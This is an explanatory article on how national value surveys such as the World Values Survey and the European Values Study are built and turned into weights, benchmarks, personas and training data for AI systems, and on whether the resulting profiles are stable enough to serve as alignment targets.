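# Are survey-based national value weights stable enough to serve as AI alignment targets?

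## National value surveys and the profiles drawn from them

A national value survey is a long questionnaire that researchers give to a sample of a country's residents and repeat every few years. They keep the wording as similar across countries as translation allows. From the answers, they work out what people in each country consider important and whether that is changing. The World Values Survey (WVS), the European Values Study (EVS) and the European Social Survey (ESS) do most of this work in Europe, and the WVS also covers the other inhabited continents. Outside researchers can use the data for free. *WVS World Values Survey*, from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, reports that more than 4,000 publications are based on the WVS.

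An alignment target is whatever a developer trains, prompts or programs an AI system's behaviour to match. A developer might base one on a survey because surveys provide published numbers from thousands of interviews, in the same format for many countries. Without a survey, the developer would often have to guess what people in a country value.

A national value profile is the set of scores, weights or answer distributions that a survey yields for one country. The conclusions a profile can support depend on how researchers collect and process the answers.

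### Values and opinions

Survey researchers define a value as a general idea of what is worth having or doing that a person applies across situations. Examples include security, tradition, pleasure and fairness to strangers. An opinion concerns a single issue. Two neighbours may both oppose a new motorway, one because it would destroy a wood and the other because it would raise taxes, so their shared opinion reveals little about their values.

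Values also compete. Nearly everyone thinks that safety and freedom are good, so people differ mainly in how much of one they would give up for the other. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built his theory of basic values on this point. The theory distinguishes ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025), which Schwartz co-authored, describes how the theory places them in a circle according to whether they motivate compatible or conflicting goals. A later refinement splits the ten into 19.

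Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they infer them from survey items, each of which is a question with its answer options. Items vary considerably in how closely they reflect a value in the strict sense. The European Values Study's *About EVS* lists its subject as ideas, beliefs, preferences, attitudes, values and opinions. The item on whether abortion can ever be justified seems to measure an opinion on one issue, yet it helps determine a country's place on the best-known map of national values.

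### Who runs the surveys, and how

The EVS is the oldest of the three. An informal group of academics planned it in the late 1970s, as the first elections to the European Parliament approached, to find out whether Europeans shared values and whether Christian values still permeated European life. The first interviews took place in ten countries in 1981. A foundation based at Tilburg University in the Netherlands now runs the study and repeats it every nine years, in rounds called waves. The number of participants varies, with 47 countries or regions in 2008 and 37 countries in 2017.

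National value surveys usually have small samples. The European Values Study (EVS) gives an effective sample size per country of 1,000 people in 1981, 1,500 in 2008 and 1,200 in 2017 in its *EVS Methodology*. An effective sample size of 1,200 means that the sample should be as precise as 1,200 people picked independently of one another. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a country where interviewers work in a limited number of towns needs more than 1,200 interviews to reach that precision. In the 2017 wave, countries with fewer than two million inhabitants needed an effective sample of only 1,000, according to the EVS's *Methodology EVS 2017*. The sample is drawn from everyone aged 18 or over who lives in a private household, whatever their nationality or language. In the early waves, countries could use quotas, which let interviewers choose respondents as long as they filled set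 numbers of, say, young men and older women. Since 2008 the EVS has accepted only random samples.

The WVS grew out of the EVS after research groups on other continents borrowed its 1981 questionnaire. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart led the effort to turn these surveys into a worldwide project. A non-profit association registered in Stockholm, with its secretariat in Vienna, now runs it. Its waves have started roughly every five years since 1990, and each takes several years to complete. *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, counts 120 societies over the seven finished waves.

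In each country a principal investigator hires a local fieldwork organisation and is responsible to the association for the sample. According to WVS Indonesia, the project's Indonesian team, the standard method is an interview in the respondent's home, and the sample must represent at least 95% of the country's population. The sampling rules are less strict than those of the EVS. The association prefers a full probability sample, in which every resident has a known chance of selection, but this may be prohibitively expensive, according to the guidelines reproduced in the survey catalogue IHSN. In South Korea, a typical case, Gallup Korea aimed for a sample of 1,200 adults in wave 7 and left out the island of Jeju, which has less than 1% of the population, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*.

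The two organisations pooled their most recent complete waves into a joint file that holds only the items common to both questionnaires. The European Values Study reports that the file contains 102 surveys with more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions. That averages about 1,530 respondents per survey (own calculation). There are more surveys than countries because some countries took part in both programmes.

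The ESS has a tighter schedule, with a new round every two years since 2002. A consortium with European research infrastructure status runs it from City St George's, University of London. The University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available* (2025) reports that 31 countries supplied data for Round 11 (2023–2024). National samples tend to be larger than in the other two programmes. The World Bank's *European Social Survey 2012, Round 6* (2017) lists 54,673 respondents in 29 countries, an average of about 1,885 per country (own calculation).

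For a long time the ESS was also the strictest about interviewing. Its organisers conducted the first nine rounds only face to face, so that no difference between countries could come from the mode of interview. Because of the pandemic, nine countries switched to web and paper questionnaires for Round 10, while 22 kept their interviewers. The European Social Survey's *Data Collection* also reports that response rates had already been falling for years.

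### The newest waves in late 2026

All three programmes are between data sets. The World Values Survey (WVS) began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish in 2026, but Riksbankens Jubileumsfond now gives the end date as the end of 2028. Some countries finished their interviews long ago. In South Africa, Ipsos conducted them between October and December 2024. The download menu on the WVS page *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)* still stops at wave 7, which closed only in April 2024 and includes an Indian survey from 2023, after the wave's official dates.

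Fieldwork for the sixth EVS wave began in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. The European Values Study announced that several countries were collecting data in October 2026 and others had yet to begin, some of them not until 2027. The questionnaire keeps its long-running time-series items and adds six areas from European Union policy documents, including the rule of law and non-discrimination. The EVS and the WVS have agreed to collect data jointly in Europe this time (European Values Study, 2023). The United Kingdom is fielding both surveys in the same year, according to King's College London, which runs them there.

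The method of interview is changing as well. According to *EVS in a nutshell*, from the Swiss social-science centre FORS, Switzerland used both interviewers and an online questionnaire in 2017, but its 2026 survey is entirely online, with a gross sample of 8,000 people. The ESS is making the same move across the whole programme. In *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*, Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026) expected 31 countries to take part in Round 12, with 28 of them doing half their interviews face to face and half by web or paper. The split is meant to give data users an estimate of how far the mode alone shifts the answers. In *You Get How You Ask For*, Verdoes found that it does shift them on average among 15,000 of the round's respondents. From Round 13, in 2027 and 2028, the ESS will no longer conduct ordinary interviews, though a fieldworker may help people who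 could not otherwise take part.

Fieldwork for Round 12 began in September 2025, and Hanson and colleagues planned data releases for November 2026 and April 2027. A profile drawn up in October 2026 therefore relies, for most countries, on answers given between 2017 and 2024.

### The distribution of answers to one item

The simplest kind of profile gives the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer to a question, with no further processing. In both the WVS and the EVS, for example, respondents rate religion as very, rather, not very or not at all important in their lives. In data from 2000, 98% of Indonesian respondents chose "very important", compared with 3% of Chinese respondents.

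A distribution preserves disagreement that an average would hide. If the four options are numbered from 1 to 4, a country where half the people choose 1 and half choose 4 has a mean of 2.5. A country where half choose 2 and half choose 3 has the same mean, but a policy that pleased the second country might anger half the people in the first.

Each distribution covers only one survey item, so even the couple of hundred from a full questionnaire don't show what a country would choose when two good things conflict. A respondent can rate religion, family, work and leisure all as very important.

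### A score on a dimension

Inglehart and his fellow political scientist Christian Welzel compressed ten indicators into two numbers per country. One number runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival to self-expression values. Plotted against each other, they give the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. These are the indicators, five for each dimension:

| Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
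|---|---|
| How important God is in the respondent's life | Whether order and stable prices come before free speech and a say in government |
| Whether children should learn obedience and faith, or independence and determination | How happy the respondent is |
| Whether abortion can be justified | Whether homosexuality can be justified |
| How proud the respondent is of his or her nationality | Whether the respondent has signed, or would sign, a petition |
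| Whether more respect for authority would be a good thing | Whether most people can be trusted |

The last item on the right is one of the most widely used in social science. It asks respondents to choose between two answers: generally speaking, most people can be trusted, or one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. Despite the different subject, it belongs to the same dimension as the items on petitions and homosexuality because, across countries, the answers rise and fall together. Inglehart and Welzel found the groupings with factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces many correlated answers with a few underlying dimensions. Their two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation between countries in the ten indicators.

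A respondent's score on one dimension is then a weighted sum:

score = b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₁₀z₁₀

Each z is the respondent's answer to one indicator, after subtracting the mean for all respondents in the pooled data and dividing by the standard deviation. Each b is a weight from the factor analysis, large for indicators that belong to the dimension and near zero for the rest. A country's score is the mean of its respondents' scores. Sweden has the highest score for self-expression and Russia has one of the lowest. Morocco and Zimbabwe are towards the traditional and survival ends of the two scales.

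Zero on such a scale is the average of whichever surveys went into the pool. It does not mark a neutral attitude, and if the analyst adds twenty countries, every other country's score can shift without anyone having changed their mind. The number of dimensions is a choice too. The technique that Inglehart and Welzel used forces the two to be uncorrelated; in 2013 Welzel proposed a different pair, emancipative and secular values, which he allowed to correlate, and they do. (Whether a given answer reflects the same underlying value in every country is a separate dispute.)

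### A priority score among competing values

Schwartz's portrait questionnaire measures values indirectly. Respondents read or hear a short description of a person and rate how much that person is like them, on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The version that the ESS used through Round 11 had 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. One of the tradition portraits describes someone who considers it important to be humble and modest and tries not to draw attention.

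To score the survey, the analyst first reverses the ratings, so that 6 means "very much like me", and averages each respondent's ratings of the portraits that belong to each value. The analyst then centres the ten averages by subtracting the respondent's mean rating over all 21 portraits from each one. The country's score for a value is the mean of its respondents' centred scores.

Researchers centre scores by subtracting each respondent's average rating, because people use rating scales differently and some say that nearly every portrait resembles them. For example, a hypothetical respondent who scores 5.0 on tradition and averages 4.8 over the whole questionnaire has a centred score of +0.2. Another who scores 4.5 on tradition and averages 3.7 overall has a centred score of +0.8. The second respondent rates tradition lower than the first but gives it higher priority relative to his other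 values.

Each respondent's centred ratings add up to zero across the 21 portraits, so a country's score on one value can rise only if its score on at least one other falls. A negative score means that people rate a value below their own average, not that they reject it. Of the three kinds of profile, the Schwartz score therefore comes closest to describing trade-offs, but it is also the easiest to misread as approval or rejection of a value.

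The European Social Survey's value series has a gap in Round 10 and a change of questions in Round 12. The survey's guidance on Round 10 notes that the nine countries that did not use interviewers, including Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden, used a shortened questionnaire that left out the value portraits. Round 12 introduced a new set of 20 portraits, each a single sentence in gender-neutral wording. The one for humility now reads "It is important to this person to be humble." Sommer and colleagues warn that old and new scores are not directly comparable. They expect the relative importance of the values to stay largely the same, both within and between countries, but say nobody can check this until the data are available.

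## How survey answers become weights for an AI system

Before an AI system can act on a survey, someone has to decide which answers stand for which value and how much each value counts in a choice. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) made these decisions for 34 European countries and published the resulting numbers. They wanted to merge the values of many people or countries into one set that an AI system could follow, and they tried their method on data from the European Values Study.

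### Two values and three survey items

The method describes each country with value weights and judgement scores. A value weight, between 0 and 1, measures the priority given to one value over another, with 0.5 meaning indifference. A judgement score, between −1 and 1, measures how good or bad an action is in light of one value. The method needs both because people can share a value and still disagree about what it requires. In the paper's example, people show respect at a funeral by wearing black in Western cultures and white in Asian ones.

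For Europe, the researchers chose two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, adoption by homosexual couples and divorce. The weights come from the survey question on how important religion is in the respondent's life. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the numbers, explains that anyone who answers "very" or "rather" important counts as religious, and everyone else as non-religious. The religious share is the country's weight for religiosity, and the remainder is its weight for permissiveness. In Poland, where 80% count as religious, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20.

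The judgement scores come from two other items. One asks whether divorce can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The other asks whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, on a five-point scale of agreement. The researchers rescale the answers to run from −1 to 1. The average among religious respondents becomes the score under religiosity, and the average among non-religious respondents becomes the score under permissiveness. If the rescaling is linear, a divorce score of 0 equals 5.5 on the original scale, and religious Poles' score of −0.17 equals about 4.7 (own calculation). The method also requires scores for *not* divorcing and *not* adopting. The survey has no items on these, so the researchers use the divorce and adoption scores with the sign flipped.

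Here are nine of the 34 rows:

| Country | Weight: religiosity | Weight: permissiveness | Adoption, religious | Divorce, religious | Adoption, non-religious | Divorce, non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 0.22 | 0.78 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Denmark | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Germany | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
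| Hungary | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.27 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Russia | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.59 | 0.08 | −0.56 | 0.20 |
| Italy | 0.66 | 0.34 | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Poland | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.49 | −0.17 | −0.20 | 0.34 |
| Georgia | 0.94 | 0.06 | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.32 |

The arithmetic is simple but relies on large assumptions. A weight of 0.66 for Italy means that about two thirds of Italians call religion important. The method treats this share as the strength of a preference, as if Italy as a whole favored religiosity over permissiveness by 0.66 to 0.34. A country where two thirds of people care a little about religion would get the same weight as one where two thirds care about it above all else.

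The three items also don't ask respondents how much they value permissiveness. The researchers assign that value to everyone who finds religion unimportant, and the table suggests that the label is often inaccurate. In 18 of the 34 countries, the adoption score under permissiveness is negative (own count). Religious Swedes are more accepting of both actions than non-religious Poles.

The adoption score has a similar problem, since a respondent could think that gay couples make good parents and still oppose a change in adoption law, or the reverse. The journal version of the work, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), kept the numbers but renamed the action "homosexual couples' parenthood", which is closer to the survey question.

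The 2022 paper gives no rule for turning one country's numbers into a choice. The obvious candidate is a weighted sum, which multiplies each judgement score by the weight of its value and adds the results. For divorce, this gives 0.80 × (−0.17) + 0.20 × 0.34 = −0.07 in Poland and 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.59 = 0.47 in Germany (own calculations). Because the weights are the relative sizes of the two groups and the scores are the groups' averages, each sum is the country's average answer to the divorce item, apart from rounding and skipped questions, and the item on religion has no effect. The weights affect the result separately only when a developer merges them across countries or applies them to scores from another source.

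Lera-Leri and colleagues write that their study is "far from aiming at providing realistic insights about European values" and serves only to illustrate the method. The 2024 version also calls the study a simplified example.

### Merging 34 countries into one profile

The researchers' real subject is the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the countries' profiles into one. They look for the consensus that lies closest to all 34 countries, and the result depends on how they define "closest". For the religiosity weight, the distance to be minimised is:

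distance = (c₁|w₁ − w|ᵖ + c₂|w₂ − w|ᵖ + … + c₃₄|w₃₄ − w|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here w₁ to w₃₄ are the countries' weights, w is the consensus weight and c₁ to c₃₄ are the countries' levels of influence, which can be equal or proportional to population. (The published formula has a matching term for permissiveness, but it doesn't change the best w.) The exponent p determines how much a large gap counts compared with several small ones. The researchers merge the judgement scores separately with a formula of the same form, so they can choose a different p for those scores.

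With p = 1, the formula adds up the plain gaps. Lera-Leri and colleagues call this the utilitarian setting because it stays close to the majority. If every country has equal influence, the total is smallest at the median, the middle value when the countries are ranked. With 34 countries there are two middle values, Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51, and every number between them gives the same total (own calculation from the rounded weights). The researchers report a consensus of 0.504 and note that religiosity is barely ahead. A consensus of 0.49 would fit the formula equally well but would put permissiveness ahead.

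With p = 2, the formula squares the gaps, and the researchers prove that the consensus is the ordinary average, weighted by influence. If influence is equal, the average is 0.534 (own calculation).

With p = ∞, only the largest gap counts. The researchers call this the egalitarian setting and link it to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by its worst-off member. The published consensus weight of 0.58 is halfway between the lowest country weight, Czechia's 0.22, and the highest, Georgia's 0.94. The other 32 countries could have any weights between those two without changing the consensus. The formula also no longer includes the countries' influence, so population doesn't matter.

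The published consensus weights for religiosity are:

| Setting | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| Halfway setting | 0.543 | 0.512 |
| p = ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

The halfway setting is the p whose consensus is equally far from the results for p = 1 (utilitarian) and p = ∞ (egalitarian). It differs between weights and judgement scores. When population determines each country's influence, p = 2.5 is on the egalitarian side for the scores but slightly on the utilitarian side for the weights, so a developer who picks one p for both might accidentally mix the two principles.

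At p = 1, counting by population rather than by country reverses the order of the two values, even though the survey answers are the same. It also raises the consensus score for adoption from −0.288 to 0.007 under religiosity, and from −0.054 to 0.187 under permissiveness. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the shift to populous countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain, where permissiveness has the higher weight. The choice of p also determines how much an error in one country's weight affects the result.

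### The same weights in 2026

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reused these value systems to test a different way of merging them. They object that a single consensus may represent nobody. The European weights support this objection, since only Hungary, Lithuania and Russia have a religiosity weight within 0.05 of the 0.504 consensus (own count). Their method therefore sorts countries into groups and finds a separate consensus for each group.

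Each country gets a tolerance, a limit on how far an agreement may depart from its own numbers. The algorithm then repeatedly moves each country's numbers a little towards those of every country within tolerance and a little back towards their starting point. When two countries' numbers get too far apart, the algorithm cuts the link between the countries. The countries still connected at the end form a group.

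The researchers measured the distance between every pair of countries and used the quartiles of those distances as tolerances. The first quartile, the strictest setting, produced 11 groups of countries. The median produced two, and the third quartile put every country in the same group. The EVS has no item on how far respondents would compromise, so the researchers had to choose the tolerance themselves, and that choice determines how many value systems they find in Europe.

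The original weights also affect how strongly this method penalises changes to a country's judgement scores. The penalty for moving a score is the squared gap divided by (1 − weight)², so the higher a country's weight for a value, the larger the penalty for changing its scores under that value. The religiosity weight, which comes from the share of people who call religion important, is 0.94 for Georgia and 0.22 for Czechia. The same gap in a score under religiosity therefore carries a penalty 169 times as large for Georgia as for Czechia (own calculation).

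When the countries are divided into two groups, most of Eastern Europe joins Italy and Portugal in the religious group, and most of Western Europe is in the permissive group. The paper states that the religious group rates both divorce and adoption higher than the permissive group does. In the original table, however, only Portugal has a positive adoption score under religiosity among the 17 countries where religiosity has the larger weight (own count), so the labels on the two groups were probably swapped. The paper also reports 36 participating countries, but the table lists 34.

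Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say they aren't trying to rank divorce against adoption, so the slip does no practical harm. But the example shows how easily such numbers are reused. A set of weights that its makers offered as an illustration became the input to a new method four years later, with no new survey data.

Both research groups also tested their methods on a Dutch consultation about energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided 100 points among six policy options and explained their choices in writing, and other researchers estimated each resident's values from both. These weights concern the decision the municipality had to make, whereas the European weights come from a general question about religion in people's lives, and the researchers connected the answers to decisions themselves.

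### Benchmarks that use national answers as the answer key

Most researchers who use national surveys in AI alignment don't assign an explicit weight to each value. They work with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and use answer distributions or data on individual respondents. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such data sets, including GlobalOpinionQA, which focuses on national answer distributions, and WorldValuesBench, which keeps the demographic details of World Values Survey respondents.

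Survey answers are often used as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested how well models reproduce WVS answers in 59 countries. They described 2,420 types of people to the models by country and by characteristics such as age or education. For each type, they asked survey questions and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer option. They then compared these probabilities with real respondents' answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Accuracy is 1 minus the divergence, averaged for each country. The models were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced countries.

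The distribution of human answers is fixed here, and models are scored against it. It never enters the model, but it determines which model scores best, so a developer who selects or tunes models by that score makes the distribution an alignment target.

Such a key could also include groupings other than country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares ten commercial models with respondents to the European Social Survey. Country alone accounts for about as much of the variation in how well the models match respondents as 15 social and demographic variables combined. Country and these variables complement each other, so a key made only of national figures leaves out some of this variation.

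### Prompts and personas

A developer can also put information about a country into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. The simplest version only names the country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with 101 questions derived from the WVS. Such a prompt contains no survey results, so the model has to rely on what it learned about the country in training. The survey is used only to check the model's answers.

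Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, put the survey answers themselves into the prompt. They took a sample of WVS respondents' answers to the items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, rewrote each answer as a short description, and combined each respondent's descriptions into a persona. The model then answered other WVS questions as each persona, and the researchers averaged the results by country.

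The researchers tested the personas on ten countries, nine of them at the outer edge of the map. For most combinations of model and country, the personas came closer to the real national averages than prompts with a country name or demographic details did. The gains were largest for countries that the models otherwise represented poorly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the personas made only a modest difference, which suggests that the survey answers already contained most of the information the country name would have added.

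The personas still agreed with one another too much, so the researchers spread out the model's answers until they varied about as much as real people's, while keeping the average the same. This method therefore takes both the sampled respondents' answers and the target level of disagreement from the survey. A developer can replace both without retraining the model.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training data, includes the most literal case of a fixed input. One of its comparison methods puts a country's scores on nine cultural dimensions directly into the model's instructions. The scores came from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies.

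### Training data made from survey answers

Agarwal and colleagues built a set of roughly 500,000 training examples from the joint EVS/WVS file. They started from 59 groups of related questions and kept the 41 that concern what people ought to do or prioritise. They dropped questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services. They then selected 100 respondents in each of 20 countries, matched to the national population by sex, age and education.

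For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model received the respondent's answers and demographic details. It wrote a realistic request for advice and two replies, one that fits the answers and one that doesn't. A second pass expanded both replies to read like an AI assistant's. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for each of five countries, using a method that makes the fitting reply more probable than the other.

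The conversion was tested by guessing each respondent's country from the data. The guesses were right 89.4% of the time with the original survey answers and 78.0% with the generated examples, compared with 20% by chance. The trained models were then tested on 900 everyday dilemmas, and the results were compared with the GLOBE scores. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' replies more typical of their own country's values.

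The survey figures determine the mix of training examples in this procedure, with no separate weight for religiosity or any other value. If 70 of a country's 100 respondents call religion important, roughly 70% of the examples on that subject will lean that way. Training spreads these proportions through the model's parameters, where nobody can look them up or correct them one at a time. A new survey wave would require new examples and another round of training. The test also uses fixed figures, the GLOBE scores, which describe managers and appeared in a 2004 book.

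Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, think that national labels are too coarse for this purpose because they hide differences within a country. They built 56,152 training examples from the WVS by grouping respondents who share demographic characteristics and keeping only those who also agree in their values. That gives the model a clear pattern to learn, but it removes people who disagree with others like them, whom a national profile ought to include. Zhu and colleagues report that the trained model picked the right answer 48.6% of the time for respondents from demographic groups that were new to it, compared with 45.1% for the much larger DeepSeek-v3.2.

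### Value profiles as control settings

In steering, a developer tells a model how strongly to express each value, without changing the model itself. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models and 32 values, using settings of −2 ("strongly rejects"), −1, +1 and +2 ("strongly values"). Another language model then ranked each reply against texts of known strength to score how strongly the reply expressed the value, from −10 to 10.

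The researchers also built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion-survey questions and answers. They used the profiles to steer three models in predicting each group's most common answer. Compared with prompts that only named the group, the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for one model, from 51.2% to 55.7% for another and from 56.8% to 59.1% for the third. These groups are all American, but a developer could use the same procedure with a country's profile.

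Steering is the looser use closest to Lera-Leri and colleagues' construction, because someone enters an explicit number for each value. But the model doesn't always express a value at the strength entered. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet barely changed on values such as benevolence, even when told to reject them strongly. When the researchers set five values at once, the one at +2 largely determined the result, and negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. A model that responds this coarsely would probably not behave differently with a weight of 0.48 than with one of 0.51.

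### Deployed systems

None of these papers reports a deployed system that uses national survey weights as fixed inputs. Everything described above is a research method or a test. The lack of such reports is weak evidence about commercial practice, since a company doesn't have to publish how it adapts a product to a country.

Developers build models for particular countries and regions. Agarwal and colleagues describe such models, including Jais for Arabic and Nanda for Hindi, as tailored to local languages and communities. They also cite earlier work that found regional models "fluent but foreign", because they had learned the local language but still reflected American values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a similar gap between models and users, based on a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about the replies they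 preferred. People's preferences varied widely, but all 21 language models compared leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

This research has at least one link to a national programme. Kim and colleagues did part of their steering research within South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, which the country's science ministry organises. They don't say whether the Korean model will use a value profile.

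## What it means for a value profile to be stable

A developer who enters a national value profile as a fixed input does not measure it again while the system is in use. This does no harm if the system would have behaved the same way with a second measurement. That depends on how much the survey results vary and how the system uses them.

### Levels, ranks and decisions

A profile has level stability if a country's score stays the same when researchers repeat the measurement. It has rank stability if the order of the countries stays the same, even if all their scores change. It has decision stability if an AI system makes the same choices with the new profile as with the old one.

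The religiosity weights for 34 European countries show how these can come apart. Lera-Leri and colleagues take a weight above 0.5 to mean that a country prefers religiosity to permissiveness. Suppose that a system follows whichever value has the larger weight, and that a second survey produces the following results (the second-survey figures are invented):

| Country | Published weight | Second survey | Preferred value before | Preferred value after |
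|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.51 | 0.41 | Religiosity | Permissiveness |
| Slovakia | 0.58 | 0.48 | Religiosity | Permissiveness |
| Georgia | 0.94 | 0.84 | Religiosity | Religiosity |
| Poland | 0.80 | 0.83 | Religiosity | Religiosity |
| Romania | 0.82 | 0.81 | Religiosity | Religiosity |
| Armenia | 0.83 | 0.80 | Religiosity | Religiosity |

Russia, Slovakia and Georgia each lose 0.10 and keep their order, but the system's behavior changes for Russia and Slovakia. Its behavior stays the same for Poland, Romania and Armenia, even though their order reverses. If all 34 weights fell by 0.10, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation between old and new weights would be 1, but Belarus, Russia and Slovakia would switch to permissiveness and Azerbaijan would land on exactly 0.50 (own calculation).

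If every country's weight stayed exactly the same, the order and the decisions would too. But repeated surveys seldom agree exactly, so in practice level stability means that scores stay within some small margin, which isn't always enough to preserve the order or the decisions. For example, a fall of 0.02 takes Russia below 0.5. A country's rank can also change when its own level is stable, because countries ranked near it can move past it.

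Psychologists have long treated these questions separately. Saunders (1954), in *On the Stability of Psychological Measures*, listed three visible effects of instability: a change in the mean, the variance or the ranking. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave 270 young adults Schwartz's portrait questionnaire three times, at four-year intervals. Across the ten values, the correlation averaged 0.69 between the first and second rounds and 0.77 between the second and third. These correlations measure how well respondents kept their places relative to one another, so the researchers examined changes in the values' average importance separately.

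Educational testing also has a theory that explains why levels are harder to pin down than ranks. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, works through an invented example in which people write essays on set topics and raters mark them. A difficult topic lowers everyone's mark. That distorts each writer's level but leaves the ranking alone. The ranking changes only if some writers find the topic harder than others do. With countries in place of writers and question wordings in place of essay topics, a simplified version of his equation is:

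score = overall average + country effect + wording effect + country-by-wording effect + remaining error

The wording effect raises or lowers every country equally. The country-by-wording effect differs between countries, so it can change their order. Errors in level and errors in relative position both include the country-by-wording effect and the remaining error, but only errors in level include the wording effect. In Brennan's example, with three topics and two raters, the standard error is 0.35 for levels and 0.30 for relative positions. A cut-off at 0.5 depends on the level, so evidence that countries keep their order is weaker support for the European weights than it may seem.

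The gap can be large even when the ranking holds up well. *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores* (Breit, Scherrer and Preckel, 2022) cites a recommendation that the correlation between two rounds of an intelligence test should be at least 0.80 before anyone bases a decision about a pupil on the score. Even at 0.80, the margin of error is about 13 IQ points either way.

Breit and colleagues also check whether a pupil's strengths and weaknesses fall into the same categories the second time, which is close to decision stability. One of their measures is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two rounds after a correction for chance. If Russia, Slovakia and Georgia lost 0.10 and the other 31 countries did not change, 32 of the 34 would keep the same preferred value, and kappa would be 0.88 (own calculation). Under the guidelines they cite, any kappa above 0.81 counts as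 almost perfect, even though the preferred value would have changed for users in Russia and Slovakia.

### Error and real change

If a second survey puts Russia at 0.41, religion may have become less important to Russians, in which case the developer should probably update the profile. The figure could also have changed only because the new survey used a different translation or reached different people, and then it may be no better than the old one.

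Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, draw this distinction for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Measurement error occurs when the recorded answer isn't the correct one. True change occurs when the correct answer itself has changed. For a country's score, the relationship is:

observed difference = real change + (error in the second survey − error in the first)

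A single survey can't separate a country's true score from measurement error. A reported 0.51 could be a true 0.51 with no error, or a true 0.48 with an error of +0.03. A second survey shows how much the reported score changed, but that difference also combines real change and error. A fall of 0.10 could be a real fall of 0.20 partly offset by an error of +0.10. For the same reason, two identical results don't prove that a country's values stayed the same.

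Errors also don't necessarily cancel out across a thousand respondents. Smith and Stephenson point out that random errors leave the mean of a continuous scale unchanged but pull a two-way split towards 50–50. The religiosity weight is a two-way split, so if the true share in Georgia were 0.94 and one answer in ten were wrong at random, the measured share would be 0.85. A true share of 0.51 in Russia would become 0.508 (own calculations). Such errors shrink the differences between countries, but they can't move a country across 0.5 as long as fewer than half the answers are wrong.

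Systematic errors are less predictable. People may exaggerate how important religion is to them because their neighbours expect it. If they exaggerate equally in every survey, the error cancels out when the surveys are compared, and the country looks stable even though its measured level is wrong. Smith and Stephenson therefore do not treat consistency as proof of accuracy, since respondents can repeat a false answer.

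Researchers can separate error from change only by adding information or assumptions. They can conduct two surveys so close together that values have little time to change, which makes error the likely explanation for any difference. They can also interview the same people at least three times. If answers differed only because of random error, the first and third interviews would agree about as well as the first and second. Extra disagreement over the longer interval suggests real change. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* used three-wave panels to estimate the reliability of 293 items.

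Three interviews aren't enough by themselves, because the calculation also relies on an assumption about how people change. The usual model assumes that a person's position at one interview depends on their position at the previous interview, but not on any earlier one. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that small departures from this assumption can badly bias the result. The WVS and the EVS also draw new respondents for each wave, so they normally can't follow individuals this way.

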